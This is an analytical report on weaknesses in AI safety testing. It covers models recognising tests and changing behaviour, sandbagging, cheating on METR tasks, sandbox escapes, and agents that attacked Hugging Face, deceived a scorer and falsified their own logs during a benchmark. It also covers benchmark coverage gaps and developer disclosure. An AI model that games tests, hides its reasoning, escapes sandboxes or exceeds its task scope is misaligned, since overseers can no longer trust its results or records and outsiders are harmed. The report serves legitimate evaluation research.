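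Newer models from several developers follow the same trend. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports a finding by the lab Neo Research that Chinese models went from near-zero awareness of being tested to almost the American level within months. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) names Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among them. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, voiced suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic acknowledged that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

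Rates from different tests are seldom comparable. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that the model, released in 2025, called out the test or refused to answer about 13% of the time. Li and colleagues cite a rate that rose from 20% to 80% during training. Both figures come from the model's system card, the document in which its developer describes it. They presumably differ because they count different things in different tests.

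### When recognition changes behaviour

Models that recognise a test often behave no differently. During the training that Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied, o3 wrote more and more about graders and oversight, but its rate of misconduct ended close to where it had started. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.1's cheating rate barely moved, from 57% to 53%, while Fable 5.2's fell from 34% to 7%. peralice calls the result very tentative because it rests on a couple of days' work and a single added line.

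A result like Fable 5.2's makes improvements in safety scores hard to interpret. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5.2, in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain the model. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1. By the bound above, recognition alone could explain the improvement if Mythos 5.2 recognised about 85% of the scenarios, stayed within the sandbox in all of those, and behaved like Mythos 5.1 in the rest. But Claude Opus 5.5, which less often says it suspects a test, scored 3.3%, which is some evidence that better training, rather than recognition, produced much of the improvement.

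OpenAI reported in *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) that a new training method had cut o3's rate of covert actions, such as withholding relevant information, from 13% to 0.4%. The company warned that the model's growing awareness of being tested might have influenced the result.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes OpenAI's comparison of how six models respond to warnings in a test and in real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. They wrote that they were in an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, against 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases.

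What a model took to be the purpose of the test mattered more than whether it noticed the test. Models succeeded in 61.3% of runs in which they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% of runs in which they thought it was about resisting prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads. Presumably they took the warning for a planted instruction and ignored it. The researchers matched tests to real cases only approximately and studied only six models, but the result is enough to refute the assumption that awareness of a test always makes a model look better than it is.

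In an Anthropic experiment from August 2026, Qi and colleagues deliberately trained a version of Claude on badly made tasks that rewarded cheating. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, the resulting model, "Hacker Opus", cheated on benchmarks but still refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot. The researchers could get it to do things it otherwise refused by adding a visible grader and a statement that they would grade the answer. A safety test would therefore have missed this behaviour if it resembled normal conversation, or overstated the danger to ordinary users if it resembled an exam.

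Sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose, is the change in behaviour that most threatens tests of dangerous capabilities. A company that releases a model because it scored badly on a test of weapons knowledge is assuming that the model tried. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report suggests that a model might underperform to improve its chances of being deployed or to reduce how much it is monitored.

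### Three time horizons for one model

In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task disallows. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated on the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's estimate depended on how it scored such runs:

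| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the lowest estimate with Claude Opus 4.6, then several months old. The highest estimate is nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

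A hypothetical example shows how a few disputed runs can move the estimate so far. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 16-hour tasks. It succeeds without cheating in three, fails without cheating in two and cheats in five. Its success rate is 30% if the cheats count as failures, 60% if the tester leaves them out and 80% if they count as successes. On METR's logistic curve with a slope of 1, the horizon is the task length times P/(1 − P), where P is the success rate. The three rates give horizons of about 7, 24 and 64 hours.

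METR considers none of its three estimates robust. Its standard method counts cheats as failures, but this treats a model that took a shortcut as one that could not have done the work. It also relies on METR catching the cheats, since any it missed would raise the estimate. Counting cheats as successes credits the model with work it didn't do, and gives a horizon far beyond 16 hours, the longest METR trusts its tasks to measure. Leaving cheats out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most. The resulting interval runs from less than two working days to more than five years of full-time work.

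METR believes that the prompts in the harness and the exact wording of the tasks can also affect the cheating rate, so another tester might have obtained different numbers.

METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-term trend in capabilities. The judgement was reasonable, but the test designed to inform it contributed little.

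### When tests caused harm

In July 2026 AI agents harmed an outside company, Hugging Face, by attacking it in an attempt to beat a scoring rule. OpenAI was running the agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

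Many of the agents had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible to complete as specified, so they looked for another way to pass. They soon found a shortcut to the answers. But they expected the scorer to check how they had reached an answer, so they tried to deceive it, and that effort led to the attack on Hugging Face. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had no such check, and the shortcut would have worked.

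The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, written before the investigation, describes the agents' aim as stealing solutions to the benchmark. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked. If so, better protection of the answers would not have removed the motive.

Agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks, but joined it anyway. A test of whether they understood the limits of their tasks would therefore have been falsely reassuring.

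The agents also tried to falsify the records of their own actions, and succeeded in parts of about 7% of the transcripts that the investigators evaluated. All the falsification they found was small in scale, but it is still a problem for evaluators, who use such records to detect cheating. The investigators' data missed a small fraction of the activity, and the transcripts were so long that the investigators delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

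Other developers besides OpenAI were affected. According to METR, as reported by The Decoder, Anthropic had reported agents escaping from sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. These counts come without the total number of test runs, so they show that the problem is widespread but not how often it occurs.

### Strategy or pattern-matching

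Researchers disagree about why a model might behave differently in a test. The model might recognise the test and choose behaviour that serves some aim. Or tests might share features that training has linked to certain behaviour, with no aim involved.

Several findings support the pattern-matching explanation. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that the ability to detect a test grows smoothly with model size, and its sample included models far too weak for elaborate scheming. Schoen and Nitishinskaya observed that o3 used "evaluation" and "training" somewhat interchangeably, and used "Redwood", the name of a safety organisation, for almost anything connected with AI safety. Anthropic suggested that recognising a test might simply make Sonnet 4.5's ethical principles more prominent. Hacker Opus also fits this explanation, since the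 features of a graded task were enough to trigger its bad behaviour.

The best evidence that models respond to tests strategically comes from an experiment on sandbagging. OpenAI told o3 that it was being evaluated and that scoring above a certain threshold would block its deployment. In a control version, scoring below the threshold would block it. Over training, o3's reasoning about the evaluation increased significantly only in the version that gave it a reason to do badly. The two versions contain nearly the same cues, so pattern-matching on signs of a test doesn't easily explain the difference. In the version that blocked deployment for high scores, the share of runs with misconduct rose from 1.7% at the end of capability training to 10.8% in the released model. OpenAI thinks the consequences for deployment at least partly motivated this behaviour.

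The threat to block deployment may itself be a cue, perhaps one that training texts link to stories of scheming machines. The written reasoning doesn't settle the question. A participant in an online discussion of the study, *Metagaming matters for training evaluation and oversight*, compared turning o3's reasoning into one coherent story to "reading tea leaves". The experiment still shows more than a reflex response to something that looks like a test, though a model may respond to incentives in this way without any lasting aim.

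The dispute matters mainly for predicting how long a remedy will last, since the bias in today's scores is the same whatever its cause. A model that reacts to particular cues should stop reacting when testers remove them, but one whose goal is to pass will look for other cues.

### More realistic tests

The most obvious remedy is to remove the cues that reveal a test. Anthropic now builds some tests from real internal transcripts, with realistic supporting infrastructure. Business Standard reports that the company considers this helpful but insufficient, partly because its measures of test awareness are imperfect. Tests can also lose their realism as models improve, much as they lose their difficulty. OpenAI says that an environment one generation of models finds realistic may be obviously artificial to the next.

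Real conversations apparently keep traces of the model that began them, even after their last few messages are replaced. Li and colleagues removed up to nine messages from the end of real conversations and had another model write new ones. However many messages they removed, conversations that had begun with a Claude model still looked more like real use than those that had begun with a GPT or Gemini model. This doesn't prove that a model can tell such a replay from live use.

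OpenAI has better evidence for tests based on known failures. In a July 2026 article on long-running models, it describes pausing internal use of one such model after several incidents and building tests from those incidents. It reports that improvement on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use, but does not say how large the effect was. A test's realism should be checked against real use in this way, because a test can look convincing to people without predicting how a model will behave.

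Li and colleagues also recommend publishing a recognition score beside each safety result. Readers could use the score in a bound like T/(1 − a), and would see that a 1% misconduct rate is weak reassurance if the model nearly always recognises the test. Publishing the score would not make any test harder to recognise.

### Internal activations and written reasoning

Testers with access to a model's activations can check whether it recognises a test without saying so. The simplest tool is a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations at one layer, with weights chosen so that test prompts score high and real ones low. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that probes could separate the two in all six open-weight models it examined, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. This shows the models represent the difference. But at 0.7, a randomly chosen real prompt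 would outscore a randomly chosen test prompt 30% of the time, so such a probe couldn't reliably sort individual runs.

To measure the effect of recognition, Anthropic ran tests while suppressing patterns in Sonnet 4.5's activations that represented ideas such as "fake or suspicious content". The model then mentioned testing much less, and in some cases it misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness of testing explained only part of its improvement. This is the most direct evidence that recognition affects behaviour, because Anthropic changed the model's recognition without changing the task. However, making the model less alert to suspicious content may also have made it easier to mislead, which may explain some of the extra misconduct.

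Written reasoning can show that a model is thinking about being tested, but that evidence can disappear before the model is released. In a test of whether o3 would falsify records, the share of runs in which it reasoned about graders or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between the end of capability training and release, while misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya cannot yet tell whether o3 learned to behave well for the right reasons or learned not to write such thoughts down. Some of the reasoning was also hard to recognise because o3 began during training to use words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be judging it. The researchers found these only through extensive manual reading.

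Training a model not to write such things could backfire, because the model might only learn to hide them. METR credits OpenAI with not doing this, and finds GPT-5.6 Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice more serious misconduct. METR says it could become more worried if later models showed far fewer such faults, because they might have learned to evade detection. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI agreed in November to let Apollo Research examine whether the reasoning behind attempts to subvert OpenAI's safeguards would be detectable. Apollo's team of six has four months for the work.

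## What published tests leave out

Cheating and evaluation awareness distort test results, but for many kinds of harm no results are public. Suppose a hospital in Slovenia wants to know how often a model gives dangerous advice to patients who write in a regional dialect, and finds no figure. There may be no test, the developer may not have reported a score on an existing test, or the developer may have measured the rate and kept it private. The hospital cannot tell which, and the remedies differ. Building a missing test takes money and research, whereas a developer that already has a result only has to decide to publish it.

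### Popular benchmarks and the EU's list of risks

The most detailed count of missing tests starts from the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), developers of models with systemic risk who follow the code must assess at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyber offence, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Article 55 of the Act, as quoted in *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025), requires evaluation with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", which assumes that such tools exist.

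In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) examined whether popular benchmarks could serve as those tools. They reviewed the public documents of five large developers and chose five benchmarks in common use. They also added Humanity's Last Exam, which the documents did not mention, to see whether a newer test did better. The six benchmarks contain 194,955 questions, including 115,700 from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, and 58,492 from BBQ, a test for social bias.

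The code lists 13 capabilities (things a model can do) and nine propensities (things it tends to do). Experts labelled each of 597 sample questions with all the capabilities and propensities it tests. Three AI models then labelled the same sample, and Gemini 2.5 Flash came closest to the experts. Its agreement with them, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. Prandi and colleagues then used it to label the whole collection.

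| Item on the code's list | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Lack of performance reliability | 36,258 |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| CBRN capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

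With each benchmark weighted equally, an average of 61.6% of questions test for hallucination and 31.2% for unreliability. These shares overlap because a question can have several labels. Prandi and colleagues also grouped the labels by risk and put coverage at 88.2% for harmful manipulation, 1.7% for CBRN, 0.8% for cyber offence and 0.4% for loss of control.

The figure for manipulation is misleading. Prandi and colleagues calculated it by adding up the labels for hallucination, bias and three other items, so it may count some questions more than once. A wrong answer to a history question doesn't show whether a model can persuade people. Only 642 questions, or 0.3% of the collection, received the label for manipulation itself.

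The CBRN figure has a similar fault. More than half of it comes from questions that the classifier labelled as testing a "tendency to deploy capabilities in harmful ways". Nearly all of these, 1,852, are academic questions from Humanity's Last Exam. The same number of questions in the exam received the hallucination label, so the classifier may have applied the two labels together.

The validation sample was too small to check the rare labels. The whole collection has 17 CBRN questions, so a proportional sample of 597 would contain about 0.05 of them on average. The kappa scores therefore mainly measure how well the classifier recognises common labels such as hallucination.

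Prandi and colleagues argue that the zeros would remain even with a good deal of classification error. They are probably right, but mainly because nobody would expect exam questions or a bias test to measure self-replication, so the choice of benchmarks largely determined the result. Their own review found that OpenAI and Anthropic also used tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, but the collection leaves these out. Prandi and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks developers most often cite in public are poor evidence about three of the code's four risks, and on a stricter reading about all four, though they do not claim that no other safety tests exist.

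### Tests aimed at the four risks

By September 2026, each of the four risks had a public collection of tests. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) sorts 19 public benchmarks under the code's headings and reports the results of running 1,188 of their items on 18 models. The collection is tiny compared with 194,955 questions, but the researchers chose each benchmark because it bears on one of the risks.

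One study rewrites each item in four ways that should leave the harm unchanged, and places it in an invented workplace scenario with documents, earlier messages and pressure to finish a task. Scores exclude the original wording, which models may have memorised. Scores fall by 14 to 37 points when only a model's worst answer to each item counts. Much of that fall could be due to chance. A model that answers safely 90% of the time, whatever the wording, would answer all five versions safely only 59% of the time (0.9⁵), a fall of 31 points. A human rater also judged that 17% of a sample of altered items no longer tested the original harm.

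Seven of the nine developers on the dashboard score lowest on harmful manipulation, the risk that looked best covered in *Bench-2-CoP*. The rewriting may partly explain these low scores, because items on manipulation were the most likely to lose their original meaning.

Emmerson and colleagues describe loss of control in terms of deception, power-seeking and misalignment, without mentioning self-replication or automated AI research. Developers do have tests for automated research. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 lists two internal suites, with tasks such as training a language model. Outsiders can read what Anthropic reports about these tests but cannot run them on another company's model.

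Some harms go untested because researchers have only recently described them. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the AI Index, describes a study of more than 35,000 conversation excerpts from users of Replika, a companion chatbot. The study found six kinds of harm, including verbal abuse and harassment. The chapter notes that most safety frameworks do not cover harms that arise within a user's relationship with a chatbot. Tests for such harms have begun to appear, including INTIMA, a benchmark of 368 prompts that measures whether a model encourages emotional dependence or maintains boundaries. The tested models encouraged dependence more often than they maintained boundaries.

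### The empty cells

The main evidence on tests that exist but go unreported is a table in the same chapter. Stanford HAI took seven models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3, Grok 4.1, Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral 3 Large and DeepSeek-V3.2) and recorded which of nine responsible AI benchmarks each developer had reported. The nine include BBQ for bias, SimpleQA for factual accuracy, HarmBench and StrongREJECT for harmful requests, Cybench for hacking, and WMDP for knowledge useful in making weapons.

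Of the table's 63 cells, 58 are empty. Claude Opus 4.5 has three results, and GPT-5.2 and Mistral 3 Large have one each. In a matching table of nine capability benchmarks, 36 cells are filled.

At least three of the empty cells should be filled. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) gives results for WMDP, Cybench and MakeMeSay, a game in which one model tries to make another say a code word. Grok 4.1 scored between 84% and 87% on the three parts of WMDP, solved 39% of the Cybench tasks and never won at MakeMeSay. Adding these results leaves 55 cells (87%) empty and makes xAI an exception, along with Anthropic. The benchmarks in this category also measure different kinds of things. A higher WMDP score means that a model knows more that could help someone make a weapon, so it is not a sign of responsibility.

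Outside researchers may also have results where the table has an empty cell. HELM Safety, a suite from Stanford researchers, includes BBQ and HarmBench. It covers Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, for which the table lists no developer results on either benchmark. Most models from 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98 on the suite, so it is also becoming saturated.

Missing results on these benchmarks are poor evidence that a developer neglects safety. Stanford HAI notes that developers also run internal evaluations, red-teaming and alignment tests, and recent system cards support this. The card for Claude Opus 4.5 lists a virology trial, red-teaming by experts and by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and assessments by third parties. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 covers chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and high-stakes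 misalignment. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes giving outside evaluators an early version of the model, with a focus on catastrophic risk.

The reply does not help a government or customer that wants to compare models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that the company had judged an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, to pose very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 shows no new concerning properties. Readers cannot compare that verdict with xAI's refusal rates on a common scale. Published figures also change. xAI released its *Model Card* (2026) for Grok 4.6 on 12 August and five days later corrected its results on several tests, including one on self-harm and one on honesty. xAI deserves credit for listing the corrections, but outsiders are more likely to catch such errors when they can run the same test.

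### Results that stay private

In July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that xAI had not published a safety report for Grok 4. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Outsiders had only his word for this until 20 August, when xAI published the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), which included scores on AgentHarm, a test of whether agents will carry out malicious tasks.

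Some published reports describe tests without giving the results. In *Claude Opus 4.5*, thezvi complains that Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro does this for many tests, and that Anthropic's much longer system card does it in several places. Companies have decent reasons to withhold some information. Detailed results on weapons tests could show an attacker which requests are worth making, and published questions end up in training data. But a company can still say that it ran a test and whether the model crossed the company's own danger threshold.

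Some published tests report scores without naming the models. MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs AILuminate, which grades models from "Poor" to "Excellent" on their responses to prompts in 12 categories of hazard. MLCommons' *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement* compares scores with and without jailbreaks, which are inputs meant to get around a model's safeguards through role-play, misdirection or encoding. The same automated evaluator judged both sets of answers. With jailbreaks, scores fell by an average of 19.81 percentage points for 39 text models and 25.27 points for five models that also accept images. Of the text models, 35 dropped to a lower grade.

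These results are good evidence that a safety rating earned under normal use overstates safety under attack. But MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5* leaves out the models' names, so a customer cannot tell whether a particular model was among the four that kept their grade. The AI Index lists AILuminate ratings by model name, but only for older models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### Languages and dialects

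AILuminate has been available in English and French, and MLCommons is still developing Chinese and Hindi versions. The AI Index lists benchmarks for many more languages, including one suite for 64 African languages, but most of these measure comprehension, translation or school knowledge. A few, such as the Indic LLM Arena, also test safety.

The clearest measurement of a language gap comes from a test of common sense in standard Slovenian and in the Cerkno dialect. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 99.8% in standard Slovenian to 88.6% in the dialect, Mistral Medium 3.1's from 90.0% to 53.2%, and Llama 3.3's from 87.0% to 53.6%. Stanford HAI describes the larger falls as a loss of close to half the models' accuracy, but this understates them because each question offers two answers, so guessing gives 50%. Mistral Medium 3.1 was 40 points above guessing in standard Slovenian and about three points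 above it in the dialect. The test measures understanding, not safety, but a model that can barely understand questions in a dialect is unlikely to respond well to a medical emergency described in it.

Stanford HAI also cites HELM Arabic, where the regional model LLM-X scored 0.86, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.82 and GPT-5.1 0.81. This evidence is weaker because the ranking has no English scores, so it cannot show that any model is less accurate in Arabic than in English. Arabic.ai, which makes LLM-X, also helped develop the benchmark.

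A developer may wrongly believe that it has tested several languages. xAI's refusal test contains harmful requests in English, Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Russian. While preparing the Grok 4.1 model card, xAI discovered that its earlier cards had reported results only for the English prompts.

### What the incident count measures

If tests miss important harms, some of those harms should appear after release. The AI Incident Database, an open collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused harm, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. Human editors review each submission to decide whether AI was sufficiently involved. According to Stanford HAI, this review produces good records but slows additions, and the database overrepresents English-language media and highly visible cases. Totals for past years also change as editors add older incidents.

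The number of recorded incidents is roughly

N = U × h × r

where U is the amount of AI use, h is the number of incidents per use and r is the share of incidents that reach the database. If use doubled between 2024 and 2025 and r stayed the same, a 55% rise in N would mean that incidents per use *fell* by 22%. If use stayed the same and journalists became 55% more likely to report an incident, the rise would not reflect any change in harm. Nobody has measured U or r well enough to choose between such stories, though both have very probably grown.

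The OECD's monitor collects incidents automatically from news in several languages. It counted 435 in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database recorded in all of 2025. Both counts are rising, but both depend heavily on the news, so a surge in press interest would raise both.

A survey by Stanford HAI and McKinsey asked organisations directly about AI incidents instead of relying on press reports. The share reporting any incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among those that had incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%. Incidents therefore seem to have become more frequent in the organisations that had them, although this rise is based on a small part of the sample.

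The count also mixes very different events. Of the three examples Stanford HAI describes, one is a burst of antisemitic output from Grok. The other two are scams in which criminals impersonated a Chinese actor with fake videos and cloned a bankrupt American retailer's website. Scams like these could multiply even if every frontier model became safer, so the total is poor evidence that testing of frontier models is falling behind. The individual records are more useful, since testers can check each one against existing tests and see which harms no test covers.

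### Remedies for gaps in coverage

A common reporting set would require every developer to publish results on the same benchmarks. This would fill the empty cells with little extra work, because most of the tests already exist. But developers might optimise for whatever is in the set and ignore the rest. Prandi and colleagues found that BBQ supplied 96.4% of the questions on bias in their collection, although it covers only nine characteristics, mainly from a Western perspective. A permanent set would formalise that kind of dependence on a single benchmark. Prandi and colleagues suggest either one benchmark designed around the code or a portfolio of specialised ones. The portfolio seems safer because organisers can replace its parts separately.

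The tests a developer reports should also cover several properties of a model. In one experiment that Stanford HAI cites, a technique that protected the privacy of training data cut the accuracy of some face-analysis models by up to 33 percentage points. A developer that reported only privacy would appear to have improved its model.

Readers may also mistake a set of scores for a complete assessment. When Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people about their dashboard, 20 said they understood what a score represented, but only ten said they understood what it did *not* represent. Developers could guard against this by stating, for every risk on the list, whether they know of no suitable test, have not run one, or are withholding a result, and why. This would take almost no effort and would let readers distinguish cases that now look the same from outside.

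More multilingual tests are worth having, but they take a lot of work. Translating Emmerson and colleagues' 1,188 items into 20 languages would produce 23,760 items, and speakers of each language would have to check that each translation still conveyed the harm. Even then, a test in standard Slovenian would have missed the fall in the Cerkno dialect. It makes sense to start with languages that many of a model's users speak but the model understands poorly, and to have local speakers write some of the items.

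Mandatory incident reports could reveal harms that nobody has thought to test for. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) lists serious-incident reporting among the EU duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk. Such a duty should raise r, the share of incidents that become known, so the number of known incidents would probably jump at first even if harm did not. To interpret later changes in the count, regulators would also need figures on how much the models are used. Developers can report only the incidents they learn about, which excludes much of what people do with downloaded models.

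Incident reports also come too late for harms that must not happen even once. They are more useful against CBRN weapons and loss of control if the reporting duty also covers near misses, which the AI Incident Database already accepts.

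## Who does the testing and what outsiders can see

A developer that discovers a near miss or gets a worrying test result usually decides whether anyone else hears of it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI puts this information asymmetry first among its six challenges, and a table in its report lists outsiders' control over proprietary models as "None".

A developer can mislead readers in this position without publishing a false number. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a certain kind of problem, and its developer runs ten tests of 100 such problems each. The scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about five points. If the developer publishes only the highest of the ten scores, that score will average about 67%.

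An outsider can't conclude much from a missing test result, because AI companies may withhold even good results for other reasons, such as protecting trade secrets. If companies withheld only bad results, readers could treat silence as bad news, which would push every company with good results to publish them.

Outsiders can test released models, but only on the company's terms. Researchers at Stanford HAI reviewed the policies of seven major AI companies and noted that a company can restrict the accounts testers need, and that many companies block requests that would uncover safety problems. According to the NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, researchers also risk claims for breach of contract or copyright. Several commenters on the agency's inquiry proposed a legal safe harbour for research into AI risks.

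### Levels of access

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that testers will miss important problems if they can only send queries to a model, which they call black-box access. White-box access gives testers an unrestricted view of the model's internal workings, and outside-the-box access covers documents, code, training data and details of how the company uses the model. Access to written reasoning should now be treated as a separate category, because a developer can show a tester the raw chain of thought without revealing anything else about the model's internals.

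| Access | What a tester can do | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Measure responses to chosen prompts | The causes of a response, and behaviour that no prompt happened to trigger |
| Written reasoning | Look for cheating, or for suspicion that a task is a test | Reasoning that the model does not write down |
| Activations and weights | Search for weaknesses automatically, study mechanisms, retrain the model to expose dormant abilities | How the company trained, monitors and uses the model |
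| Documents, training data and staff | Check the company's claims about its own practices | Whatever the company withholds or never recorded |

If a tester asks a model for help with a weapon and it refuses, the tester cannot tell whether it could have provided that help. With access to the weights, the tester could train the model a little further until it stops refusing, and then check its answers. A developer can provide some of this evidence without handing over the weights. For the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR access through its programming interface to the raw chain of thought and to a "railfree" version of the model, presumably one with fewer safeguards.

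White-box access also makes it faster to search for failures. Suppose a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a particular sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are 125 trillion such sequences, and a tester who tried a million a day would need over 340,000 years to try them all. A tester with the weights can calculate which changes to a prompt make the model more likely to misbehave, and use that to guide the search. This sometimes fails, but it is much better than guessing.

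*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Such access works with any model design and carries fewer risks than deeper access. The paper also claims that black-box results are guaranteed to match the system's behavior in practice. Evaluation awareness has since undermined that claim, and Apollo Research (2026) argues that external evaluators therefore now need white-box access.

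The two positions are compatible because the access a tester needs depends on the claim being tested. A tester can check how accurately a model translates Slovenian by querying it, but needs more access to check that it isn't hiding something. Even with the weights, a tester cannot tell whether a company reads the alerts from its own monitoring system. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research adds that tests of the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development.

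*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) reports that external evaluators often receive limited model access, limited information and little time. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, the main attempt to measure how much developers disclose, scores companies on 100 indicators. These cover the resources used to build a model, such as data, labour and computing power; the model itself, including its evaluations; and what happens after release. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports the third edition.

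| Edition | Companies scored | Average | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 40.69 | 95 |

Much of the sharp rise and later collapse in these average transparency scores comes from changes to the Index. In 2024 companies had to submit reports, in which they disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. These disclosures explain much of the 21-point rise.

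Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were first scored in 2025, and their addition accounts for roughly eight points of the later 17-point fall. Wan and colleagues' averages for groups of companies imply that these four averaged about 22. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49.

The other nine points have several possible causes. Five companies dropped out after 2024. The researchers also changed the indicators significantly, adding new ones on data acquisition, usage and monitoring. Six of the 13 companies, including Anthropic and Mistral, did not submit reports in 2025, so the researchers gathered the information themselves. The missing report may explain part of Mistral's 37-point fall, but Meta fell 29 points even though it submitted one. OpenAI lost 14 points, Google six, Anthropic five and Amazon two.

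AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025, although it was among the top three companies in the Index. This is the best evidence that some companies became more secretive. Transparency therefore did fall, but by less than 17 points.

The Index measures disclosure, so a company could score well by describing an unsafe model in detail. Its findings about testing matter more for the evaluation gap than the average scores do. Companies usually publish test results but say too little about their methods for others to reproduce those results, and only some let third parties test a model before release. No company adequately discloses how much its training data overlap with the tests it reports, which outsiders would need to know to check for contamination.

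### When outsiders check

Outsiders have published too few checks, and those checks differ too much, to calculate how often their results disagree with developers' results. Plain benchmark scores can match closely. For example, Epoch AI and OpenAI reported the same score for GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath Tier 4, apart from rounding. The dispute over ARC-AGI-3 was only about which harness to use, since ARC Prize had measured both scores itself.

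Outside reviewers do not always agree with developers about what the evidence shows. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, and found the evidence "generally clearly represented". In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in another Anthropic risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its models, and METR objected to the survey's sample size, its wording and the coarseness of its questions. Anyone who saw only Anthropic's conclusion could not have noticed these faults.

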